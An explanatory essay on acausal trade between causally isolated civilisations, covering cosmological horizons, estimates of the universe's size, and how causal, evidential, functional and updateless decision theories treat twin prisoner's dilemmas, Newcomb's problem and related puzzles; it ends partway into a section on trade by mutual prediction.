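# Acausal trade between causally isolated agents, and whether it increases collective value

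## What acausal trade is

Acausal trade is cooperation for mutual benefit between agents who cannot affect or signal each other. Each helps the other because of what it infers about the other's reasoning. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and has drawn most interest from people who think the universe contains many civilisations that can never reach one another.

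Suppose civilisation A values glass sculptures and civilisation B values coral reefs, wherever they are. A's planets have warm shallow seas but hardly any sand, while B's are mostly desert. A could grow three reefs with the effort it needs to make one sculpture, and B could make three sculptures with the effort it needs to grow one reef. If each worked for the other, there would be three sculptures and three reefs instead of one of each, which both would prefer. But no ship or signal can travel between them. A will never see the sculptures, B will never learn whether A grew anything, and neither can reward or punish the other, so it is unclear why A should grow any reefs.

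Proponents of acausal trade answer that A's choice can be evidence about B's. In one version, mutual prediction, each agent simulates the other or proves facts about it, then decides whether to help based on the result. In the other, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the choices of many distant agents because they reason in similar ways.

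### Causal isolation

Nothing travels faster than light, so an action can influence only events within a limited region of space and time, called its future light cone. The events that could have influenced the action make up its past light cone. In a universe that did not expand, the future light cones of any two events would eventually overlap. The expansion of our universe is accelerating, so some of the light that leaves Earth today will never reach the galaxies ahead of it.

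Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out the resulting limits under ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy of constant density drives the acceleration. He measures distances by where galaxies are now. Starting today, a signal from Earth can reach galaxies out to 16.5 billion light years, a boundary that cosmologists call the event horizon. We can see much farther, to the particle horizon at 46.4 billion light years, because that light set out when everything was closer together. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within our reach. Isolation therefore begins well inside the visible sky: we can look at a galaxy as it was billions of years ago and be unable to do anything to it, ever. (The speed at which a galaxy recedes is a poor guide here. As Davis and Lineweaver, in *Expanding Confusion*, explain, astronomers routinely observe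 galaxies that have always receded faster than light.)

Two civilisations 20 billion light years apart today cannot send anything to each other's planets, but they are not isolated, because their ships could still meet in between. According to Ord, civilisations starting now cannot meet even this way if they are more than 33 billion light years apart. Civilisations that started earlier could reach further, and only places more than 125.8 billion light years apart have no causal connection at any time in their histories. For the purposes of acausal trade, two parties are isolated if neither can send the other a signal or effect, now or later, even if they share a past.

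Whether these horizons are permanent depends on dark energy. Ord notes that if it weakened until the expansion stopped accelerating, light could travel past any number of galaxies and the limits would disappear. Claims that agents beyond these horizons can never interact therefore assume that the acceleration continues. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) reports that data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument and the cosmic microwave background fit a changing dark energy better than a constant one, at 2.7 sigma, or 3.2 sigma with supernovae included. That falls short of the five sigma that physicists usually want for a discovery, and even if dark energy has changed so far, it may not change in the way that would remove the horizons.

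Galaxies beyond the horizon are the least speculative of three candidates for isolated regions. In some versions of inflation, the theory that space expanded enormously in its first instants, the expansion continues forever elsewhere and produces separate "bubble universes", possibly with different physical constants. In the interpretation of quantum mechanics that Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in its own branch of the world, and branches that have separated no longer influence one another in practice.

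Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, complains that many people conflate these kinds of parallel universe. They differ greatly in how well supported they are. The horizons follow from well-tested physics and the assumption about dark energy, and it is a modest extrapolation to suppose that galaxies continue beyond them. Bubble universes are conjecture, but evidence can bear on them. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All 0k*, point out that a confirmed small negative curvature of space would rule out one form of eternal inflation, called slow-roll, but would be compatible with bubbles. Everett branches rest on quantum mechanics, which is well established, and on an interpretation of it that many physicists reject. *Concluding Perspective* orders the cases from galaxies whose light has not reached us yet, through galaxies whose light never will, to wholly disjoint universes, and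 asks where in this sequence things stop being real. It finds no natural place to stop, but allows that some will call this a slippery slope.

### How large the universe is

An agent has more potential partners if more of the universe lies beyond the horizon. Nobody can measure the whole universe directly, so published estimates of its size are based on the curvature of space. In the simplest models, a positively curved ("closed") universe is finite, like the surface of a sphere with one more dimension, and a flat or negatively curved ("open") universe is infinite. A measured limit on curvature then gives a minimum size.

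Scott and Zibin, in *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?*, give the formula. If χ is the distance to the particle horizon divided by the radius of curvature, the number of observable-universe volumes in a closed universe is

N = 2π / (2χ − sin 2χ).

Flatter space gives a smaller χ and a larger N. Early data from the WMAP satellite gave N greater than 21 at 95% confidence, assuming the universe beyond the horizon is as uniform as the part within it.

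Writers on acausal trade tend to quote a larger figure. *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2011) concludes with 99% probability that the universe contains at least 251 observable volumes. The paper averages over flat, open and closed models, weighting each by how well it explains the data. Flat and open models count as infinite, so any weight on them raises the bound. Without the averaging, and with dark energy free to vary, the same data and the same prior over curvature give a bound of only 32. *How flat can you get?* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2009) gives a lower bound of about 5 that does not depend on the choice of prior. Its probability that the universe is infinite ranges from 67% to 98%, depending on the prior.

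Better data have since tightened the limit on curvature. *Planck 2018 results. X. Constraints on inflation* (2018) gives a radius of curvature above 81 gigaparsecs (about 264 billion light years) at 95% confidence if the universe is closed. With that radius and a particle horizon of 13.9 gigaparsecs, Scott and Zibin's formula gives roughly 900 observable volumes. More recent measurements slightly favour an open universe, according to *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026), whereas the Planck data alone had favoured a closed one. Chen and Zaldarriaga put the preference for negative curvature at about two sigma, which is weak.

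All of these bounds assume that curvature determines size, which *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) disputes. A flat space can close up on itself, like the screen of an old arcade game where a ship leaves on the right and comes back on the left. Flat space can be connected up in 18 ways, several of which are finite in every direction. If ours wrapped around on a small enough scale, the same ring of early plasma would appear in two parts of the sky. Searches have found no such matching circles, so the shortest loop through our position must be longer than about 98.5% of the diameter of the sphere from which the microwave background reaches us. That is a far weaker bound than 251 volumes. *A small Universe* (2023) concludes that if inflation lasted only slightly longer than it needed to flatten space, the universe is closed and just a few times larger than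 the part we see.

A universe hundreds of times larger than the visible one is likely under standard assumptions, and an infinite one is a reasonable hypothesis that observation cannot confirm. Scott and Zibin calculate that density fluctuations will always blur the measurement, and that the best possible lower bound is around 100,000 volumes. They conclude that the data do not imply that we have near-copies far away. Arguments about similar agents that rely on near-copies must therefore extrapolate to an infinite or at least extremely large space, or appeal to bubbles or branches. Acausal trade with an isolated civilisation that need not resemble ours requires less, because most of the visible universe is already out of reach.

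### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

A and B face a standard problem in game theory. Game theory uses utilities, which are numbers that represent how much an agent values each outcome. They are scaled so that, under uncertainty, the agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one sculpture is worth 1 to A, one reef is worth 1 to B, and each civilisation has one unit of effort to spend. The table lists A's utility first.

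| | B makes sculptures (helps A) | B grows reefs (helps itself) |
|---|---|---|
| **A grows reefs (helps B)** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A makes sculptures (helps itself)** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B helps, A gets 4 by working for itself and 3 by helping. If B does not help, A gets 1 by working for itself and 0 by helping. Working for itself therefore *dominates* helping, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. The same holds for B. If both choose the dominant option, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both helped. The bottom right cell is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, and its players are said to "cooperate" when they help and "defect" when they do not.

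People on Earth often escape prisoner's dilemmas by signing contracts, playing the game repeatedly, or caring about their reputations. Each of these remedies requires a signal or an effect to pass between the parties. Isolated civilisations can't exchange either, so they face a one-shot game with no enforcement.

Whether they can still reach 3 each depends on what makes a choice rational, and philosophers disagree about that. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal effects. Since A's act has no effect on B's, A should treat B's choice as fixed and defect, because defection gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's doing it. If B is much more likely to be making sculptures given that A plants reefs, EDT can recommend planting.

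Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best results, taking into account everywhere that procedure runs. If B runs the same procedure as A, A in effect chooses for both. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which is closely related, an agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do given each thing it might observe, and judges that policy as though the agent had not yet observed anything.

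Under the last three theories, A should cooperate only if its choice is correlated with the other agent's. Correlation is the degree to which one agent's choice changes the probability that it should assign to the other's. Without correlation, A does best to make its own sculpture under all of these theories.

### Caring about places out of reach

The table assumes that A's utility rises when B makes sculptures, even though A will never see or hear of them, and no decision theory implies this assumption. If A cared only about sculptures on its own planets, it would get 1 from making them and 0 from growing reefs, whatever B did. There would be no dilemma and no reason to trade, since nothing B could make would be worth anything to A. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, makes caring about distant events a condition of the argument, which applies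 "if we care about what happens in civilizations located elsewhere".

People already have concerns like this. They are distressed by suffering in countries they will never visit, and they wish past atrocities had not happened, though they can't change them. Someone who thinks pain is bad wherever it occurs already cares about what happens beyond the horizon. Many other wishes are local. If someone wants their own family to prosper, a civilisation a hundred billion light years away can't help fulfil that wish, however generous it is. Real agents usually have both kinds of values, and only the values that extend beyond the horizon give them anything to gain from acausal trade.

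The agent also has to think it likely enough that suitable partners exist, and it needs some idea of what they want. It can only infer both, for instance from how evolution and intelligence tend to work.

### Where the idea came from

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in his *Scientific American* column that players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should cooperate if they know one another to be equally rational. They will all arrive at the correct reasoning, whatever it is, so either all will cooperate or all will defect. He called this reasoning superrationality.

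In one of his illustrations, twenty people who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and the money is paid only if exactly one person asks. If they all reason alike, nobody wins when the reasoning tells them to ask, or when it tells them not to. If each asks with probability p, a given player wins with probability p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is greatest at p = 1/20. Superrational players would therefore each roll a twenty-sided die and ask only if it lands on a face chosen in advance. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, and no other rule shared by all twenty gives a better chance.

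Gary Drescher developed the idea in his book *Good and Real* (2006), where he tried to ground something like morality in it. He argued that an agent should treat others well partly because its own choice bears on how similar agents will choose. Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, then loosened the requirement of similarity. They worked out updateless decision theory (UDT) from 2009 onwards and considered agents who share neither a design nor a goal, but who can predict each other well enough for each to make its help depend on the other's. They also dropped the requirement that an agent know its partner exists, so that it only has to assign a probability to the partner's existence. "Trade" is a reasonable word for this version because the parties may want different things.

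Oesterheld combined Hofstadter's argument from similarity with cosmology. If the universe is very large, someone who reasons about such dilemmas in a particular way is probably not the only one who does. Their choice to take distant agents' values into account is then evidence that those agents do the same in return. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

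### "Fully" acausal trade and the cases to compare

The standard example of acausal trade is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. Stuart Armstrong's *"Fully" acausal trade* asks whether that copy is in the next room or in the next universe. A copy in the next room cannot affect your decision while you make it but will interact with you afterwards, whereas a copy in the next universe never will. Armstrong reserves the term "fully" acausal trade for the second case because a method he had devised for breaking acausal trade works between universes but not between rooms. One commenter replied that the next-room case is mostly about the later meeting and so is hardly acausal.

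If two civilisations are 20 billion light years apart, their descendants might meet, and an agreement that both sides expect to discuss one day has some of the ordinary supports of trade. Those supports are missing beyond 33 billion light years, because civilisations that far apart could never meet even if they set out today.

The baseline for judging acausal trade is isolation without cooperation, in which A makes its one sculpture, B grows its one reef, and each gets 1. Acausal trade changes only what the two isolated civilisations choose to do, and with strong enough correlation they may get 3 each. Causal contact would change their physical situation as well. A and B could then sign a contract and check that the other had kept it, or exchange sand and coral. They could also go to war over the planets between them.

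## Why a choice can count as evidence about a distant agent's choice

A cannot affect what B does. Under EDT, FDT and UDT, A may still have reason to grow reefs for B if its own choice indicates B's reliably enough. Philosophers usually start with two agents who are exactly alike, then consider agents who are less similar.

### An exact copy

An exact copy of civilisation A would also want sculptures, so the two would have nothing to trade. Philosophers get around this by giving the copies selfish aims. Suppose an experimenter duplicates a woman atom for atom and puts the two in identical sealed rooms. Each starts with 1 and cares only about her own total. Each can do nothing, or can help the other, which costs the helper c and gives the other b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs match those of the sculptures and reefs. (The experimenter pays them afterwards, so only their decisions are isolated.)

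Doing nothing dominates helping, just as it did for A and B. But Oesterheld points out that if people decide deterministically, two exact copies in the same situation cannot choose differently, so one cannot get 4 while the other gets 0. Both get 3 if they help and 1 if they do nothing, so EDT recommends helping.

Distance makes no difference to this reasoning. Leslie (1991) imagines having a double in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone at a bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done, though it isn't true causation. The guarantee holds only if the double is perfect.

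### A near copy

Two people can reason alike without being exact copies. Oesterheld describes near-copies who differ because one has forgotten a childhood memory or plays basketball better, or because they read the rules of the game in different fonts. Such differences shouldn't affect how they think about the dilemma, so each can be fairly confident that the other will make the same choice. As differences accumulate, that confidence falls, and at some point helping the other is no longer worthwhile.

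To find that point, define two probabilities:

p = P(other helps | I help)

q = P(other helps | I do not help)

The expected utilities according to EDT are then

EU(help) = 1 − c + pb

EU(do nothing) = 1 + qb

and helping is better when

(p − q) × b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference p − q must exceed 1/3. Some made-up partners show how this works:

| Partner | p | q | p − q | EU(help) | EU(do nothing) |
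|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Near copy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Generous stranger | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Selfish but similar | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

EDT recommends doing nothing for the generous stranger, who will probably help anyway, and helping the selfish partner, who probably won't. What counts is how far the player's own choice shifts the probability, and a trustworthy partner may not be one whose choice shifts with hers. (The condition is this simple because helping costs c and brings b whatever the other player does. If the value of help depended on the recipient's own choice, p and q would matter separately.)

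The player must still be uncertain what she will do for both probabilities to be defined. If she gave zero probability to doing nothing, q would be undefined. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people who are deliberating can't assign probabilities to their own options, which would leave EDT without the conditional probabilities it needs. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replied that they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce argues that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about her own acts on earlier evidence about what she tends to do.

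### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb that divides decision theorists in the same way. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both.

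Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains, so CDT recommends taking both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30% favoured two boxes and 20% favoured one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour two.

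Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner's choice plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Lewis held that it needn't come first or be regarded by anyone as a forecast. The million need only depend on a process that could predict the choice but that the choice cannot affect. The best such process is to put a replica of the chooser in the same predicament and see what the replica does, and another person in that predicament is a replica of sorts.

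EDT can recommend helping even a poor replica, whose choices correlate only weakly with the agent's own, if the help is worth much more to the recipient than it takes from the giver. Lewis averaged the probability that the two decide alike given that the agent takes the thousand and the probability that they decide alike given that she declines it. EDT recommends declining when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the notation above, the average is (p + 1 − q)/2 and r is c/b, so this is the same condition as before. For Lewis's sums of money, the average must exceed only 0.5005, barely better than chance. In the game with b = 3 and c = 1, it must exceed two thirds.

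Some philosophers object that Lewis overlooked differences between what the agents know in the prisoner's dilemma and in Newcomb's problem. This objection matters less for the twin dilemma, which stipulates that each player knows about the similarity. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand even if the prisoners were certain to decide alike. Leslie complained that Lewis had not accepted the conclusion his own points supported.

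### Why causal decision theory recommends defecting

Causal decision theorists can accept every value of p and q in the table and still recommend doing nothing. They object to using those probabilities in the calculation. Let s be the probability that the other player helps, without any supposition about what the agent does. Her act has no effect on the other's, so CDT uses s for both options:

EU(help) = 1 − c + sb

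EU(do nothing) = 1 + sb

Doing nothing is better by c, whatever the value of s. This difference doesn't depend on p or q, so no degree of correlation can change the recommendation.

The best argument for this view starts from the fact that B's choice doesn't depend on A's. Imagine a friend of A's who can see what B is doing. Whatever B is doing, the friend will want A to work for itself, because A then gets 1 more than it otherwise would. A knows this without hearing from the friend, so it would be strange for A to do the opposite merely because it can't see what B is doing. The argument doesn't require B to have chosen first, which matters because the order of such distant events can depend on the frame of reference.

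On this view, EDT treats good news as if it were a good effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Likewise, A's decision to grow reefs may be good news about B without helping to produce the sculptures.

Evidentialists reply that twins who follow EDT leave with 3 each, while twins who follow CDT leave with 1 each. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Causalists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each of the cooperating twins would have got 4 by doing nothing. They can also accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, in case a predictor comes along, but maintain that actually taking one box is irrational. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds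 that for almost any two decision theories, someone can devise cases in which one does better on average than the other, and gives a case with a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Comparing winnings therefore can't settle the dispute without a reason to give twin dilemmas more weight than Weatherson's case.

CDT also has more formal support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Andrew Bacon showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of what he calls actual value, and Michael Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. Each result supports CDT to the extent that one already accepts the standard it uses.

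Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, devised a bet that shows what holding unalterable facts fixed can lead to. Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world causes you to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Take Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

You can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, so CDT seems to recommend Bet 1. But if the past determines your choice, taking Bet 1 means P is false and you lose $1, while taking Bet 2 wins you $1. Some causalists have amended their theory to avoid this result, and others question whether this is a genuine decision problem.

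The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when an agent considers acting differently. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds the other agent's choice fixed. CDT looks weakest when the agents are exact copies, because it then gives weight to outcomes that cannot happen. It looks better as the agents become less alike, because one could then help without the other doing so.

### The smoking lesion

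The usual objection to EDT relies on a medical example. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer. Susan would enjoy smoking and is deciding whether to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, so abstaining would be evidence that she is less likely to get it, and EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. But abstaining wouldn't protect her, and most people think she should smoke, as CDT recommends.

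Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Susan can notice this desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Once she knows that she has it, her choice tells her nothing more about the lesion:

P(cancer | desire and smoking) = P(cancer | desire and no smoking).

EDT then recommends smoking as well. It uses Susan's own probabilities given everything she knows, which may differ from the frequencies among smokers in general.

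Critics of this "tickle defence" point out that people don't always know their own desires, or act on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis and John Pollock held that a decision theory should give such people the right recommendation too. Paul Horwich added that someone may know her desires but not how they produce her choice, so the choice is still informative. Ellery Eells, who had developed the defence, then produced a version that accounts for how the agent's beliefs change as she deliberates. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that even this version doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

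The tickle defence may also remove the evidential reason to cooperate. Eells himself thought it made EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He argued that the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction, so once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. By the same reasoning, a twin who knew her own beliefs and desires would learn nothing about the other twin from her decision to help.

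That conclusion seems wrong for exact copies. Susan can detect the desire before she decides, but copies share their whole deliberation, including its last steps. A player who knows what she believes and wants may still not know what she will decide. Simon Huttegger, who has worked on reconciling the two theories, notes that they can still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. Eells's argument is stronger when the players have less in common. If A resembles B only in having a generous temperament, A can observe that temperament in itself before it decides, and its decision may then add almost no evidence about B's.

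### Cooperation through a shared procedure

FDT also recommends helping an exact copy, but its reason is that both copies run the same decision procedure, not that helping would be good news. If the procedure outputs "help", each copy gets 3, and otherwise each gets 1. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents FDT's family of theories as an alternative to CDT for problems that involve similar agents or good predictors, and includes voting among these problems. If a candidate wins by 8,003 votes to 8,000, no single vote changed the result, but a way of reasoning shared by many voters might have.

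FDT and EDT disagree about a thought experiment called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and nearly perfect predictor has found out whether it does, and sends her a letter if and only if either the house has termites or she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, but not both. If she receives the letter and pays, she can infer that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse. They receive letters when their houses are sound, and lose $1,000 each time. Whether the house has termites doesn't depend on the homeowner's decision procedure, so FDT recommends refusing.

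UDT differs from ordinary EDT in how it treats information. Oesterheld imagines a game like the twin dilemma in which twenty similar players post their choices. A postal worker who has become very good at predicting the replies tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. Each player's own choice now adds almost nothing to what she knows about the others, so p and q are almost equal and EDT recommends defecting. Everyone hears much the same prediction and defects, so it comes true. Oesterheld describes the problem as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". The players would have done better with a policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker told them. UDT recommends that policy because it evaluates policies from the standpoint of someone who has not yet heard the prediction.

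This feature of UDT has a drawback. In another of Oesterheld's examples, known as counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so UDT recommends it. But once you know the coin has landed tails, following this policy means giving up $100 and getting nothing. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should use all the information she has will find this hard to accept.

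FDT and many forms of UDT face a more basic difficulty, because they need an account of what would happen if a procedure gave a different output. Hofstadter remarked that schoolchildren work out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it. The output of a deterministic procedure is a mathematical fact of the same kind. If a procedure outputs "defect", asking what would happen if it output "help" is like asking what else would be true if 507 divided by 13 were 40 instead of 39. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so logic alone gives no useful answer. Proponents of FDT have no agreed method for answering such questions.

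The gap is most serious for near copies. Two identical programs compute the same thing, but it is unclear when two different brains do, or what it would mean for them to do so to degree 0.4. EDT can represent partial similarity through p and q, though these may be hard to estimate. Proponents of FDT presumably want it to recommend cooperation with near copies too, but they have not yet supplied a formal rule that does so. Isolated civilisations are very unlikely to be exact copies, so FDT currently gives less definite guidance about acausal trade than its handling of identical twins suggests.

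### Causal theories that cooperate

A causal decision theorist will cooperate with her copies if she can commit to it before they are made. Oesterheld describes someone who learns that she will be duplicated overnight and will play against her duplicates in the morning. If she commits that evening to cooperating, she causes all of them to cooperate, so causal decision theory recommends the commitment. A commitment can't affect copies that already exist, so this argument gives her no reason to cooperate with civilisations beyond the horizon. Everett branches that separate after the commitment are an exception, because the commitment is part of their shared past.

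Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, goes further and argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think that causalists were being self-pitying when they complained that irrationality was rewarded. His argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention.

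Spohn separates the decision from the act. If you really decide before midnight to drink, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The two together are worth having, so you should decide to drink, and then drink without reconsidering. He treats Newcomb's problem the same way, with the decision to take one box causing both the act and the prediction. All the causes in this account precede their effects. Spohn still thinks that Susan should smoke, because her decision doesn't cause the lesion. But people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide only when standing in front of the boxes, after the prediction has been made. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

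Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. He presents this approach as more intuitive than Spohn's and closer to Nozick's original story.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) lists both Spohn's and Poellinger's proposals among the theories that recommend cooperating with an agent whose source code is identical. Spohn's is harder to apply when the agents are isolated. A predictor can observe someone's long-standing commitments, but A's decision can't influence what B does. At most, their decisions have similar causes, and Eells's argument applies to those causes. Poellinger's approach seems better suited to isolated agents, because knowing that two agents are alike doesn't require any influence between them.

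### The evidentialist's wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who finds CDT more convincing but has some doubt about it should usually act as EDT recommends, because more is at stake if EDT is correct.

In their main example, the boxes contain a cure for a fatal disease. Box A has one dose. Box B has ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take only box B, and none otherwise. By EDT's calculation, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. By CDT's calculation, taking both saves one more life. An agent who has 1% confidence in EDT and 99% in CDT, and weights each difference by her confidence in the theory, compares 0.088 lives with 0.99 and takes both boxes.

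If the universe is large, many other agents may face similar choices and reason in similar ways. Suppose her taking one box raises the probability that another such agent does so by one percentage point. That adds 0.088 lives to the difference under EDT and nothing under CDT, since she has no effect on the other agent. With 1,025 such agents, the difference under EDT reaches 99 lives, and even 1% confidence in EDT is enough to favour one box.

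The same weighting applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If an agent gives EDT a probability of x and CDT the rest, helping has the higher weighted value when

x × (p − q) × b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, she should help an exact copy if x exceeds 1/3, and the near copy in the table if x exceeds 2/3. Each additional partner whose choice is correlated with hers adds another (p − q) × b to the expected value of helping under EDT, so she needs less confidence in EDT to justify helping.

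The wager depends on the premise that an agent should hedge between decision theories instead of following the one she finds most plausible. MacAskill and colleagues support this premise with two cases. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking only the opaque box seems right, because if CDT is correct the agent loses only some gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold another million and the gum. Taking both boxes seems right, because if EDT is correct the agent misses out only on the gum. Neither theory supports both judgements, but hedging does. In a study they ran, participants were also more willing to take one box when more was at stake for EDT.

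Hedging also requires a common scale of value. Without one, we couldn't say that 99 lives under EDT are a larger stake than one life under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues assume that both theories assign the same value to each outcome. They argue that the theories disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved should count equally under either. This is plausible for an altruist, whose ethical views determine how good an outcome is independently of any decision theory.

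Critics could say that this choice of scale is biased toward EDT. A similar method would favour total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, over average utilitarianism. If the two theories assign equal stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism has far higher stakes in any populous world. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale doesn't always favour EDT. Suppose you are raising money for charity and can take a guaranteed $10,000 as well as a box that may contain $20,000. An evil twin faces the same choice with half the sums and gives to a cause that undoes your good work. The twin's correlated choice cuts EDT's stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's stay at $10,000. The scale can therefore favour CDT, but the paper also describes such cases as rare, so in practice EDT would still dominate.

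Evil twins raise a further problem if there are many of them, as do anti-correlated agents, who tend to take two boxes when you take one. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be a striking coincidence if the good and bad cases balanced exactly, and that any large imbalance leaves EDT with the higher stakes. But an agent who has no idea which way the imbalance goes may expect it to be zero on average, even if she is sure that it isn't actually zero. She needs some reason to expect more allies than opponents. One modest reason is that she knows at least one agent, herself, has both her values and her way of deciding. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that ordinary induction supports expecting more correlated than anti-correlated agents, unless you have reason to think you are special.

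Another reply is that EDT deserves no probability at all, because paying in XOR blackmail is plainly wrong. The wager would then no longer support EDT, but it would still support cooperation, since the argument works equally well for an agent who divides her confidence between CDT and FDT. This also means that the wager gives no clear answer where EDT and FDT disagree.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that hedging has an unsolved problem. An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then unsure how to handle that second uncertainty, and so on. They assume some solution exists.

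An infinite universe makes the wager both stronger and harder to state. If infinitely many copies of the agent each save either ten lives or one, the total is infinite either way. The paper therefore compares the expected value of each option within larger and larger regions centred on the agent, and counts one option as better if it stays ahead beyond some size. Moving people around can change which option stays ahead, so this rule conflicts with the principle that a world is at least as good as another if it contains the same people and none of them is worse off. As the region grows, EDT's stakes also grow without limit while CDT's remain the same, so any nonzero probability for EDT is eventually enough to favour the option EDT recommends. Someone who is almost certain of CDT may well see that as a reason to reject unrestricted hedging.

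## Trade by mutual prediction

Two civilisations that reason quite differently can still trade if each can predict the other well enough to make its help conditional on the other's. Civilisation A infers from its biology and astronomy that a civilisation like B probably exists beyond the horizon. It works out what B would want (reefs) and what B could make easily (glass sculptures). It then predicts whether B will make sculptures if and only if B expects A to grow reefs. If so, A grows the reefs. B reasons the same way about A.

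Let e be A's probability that such a partner exists, wants reefs and makes its help conditional in this way. Let a be the probability that the partner predicts A's choice correctly. The partner then helps with probability a if A helps, and 1 − a if A doesn't. With the payoffs used so far, EDT recommends growing reefs when

e × (2a − 1) × 3 > 1.

If A is certain of its partner, the partner's predictions must be right more than two thirds of the time, which is Lewis's threshold again. If e is one half, they must be right more than five sixths of the time. If e is one third or less, even perfect prediction doesn't justify helping a single partner.

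### The regress

The obvious way to predict someone is to simulate them. Suppose A's rule is to simulate B's decision and copy it. This works if B always helps or never does. But if B follows the same rule, A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on. More computing power doesn't help, because the simulation never ends. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that the rule would work if the players moved in turn, since the second player would see the first one's rule and help. Isolated civilisations can't do this because they can't see each other's rules.

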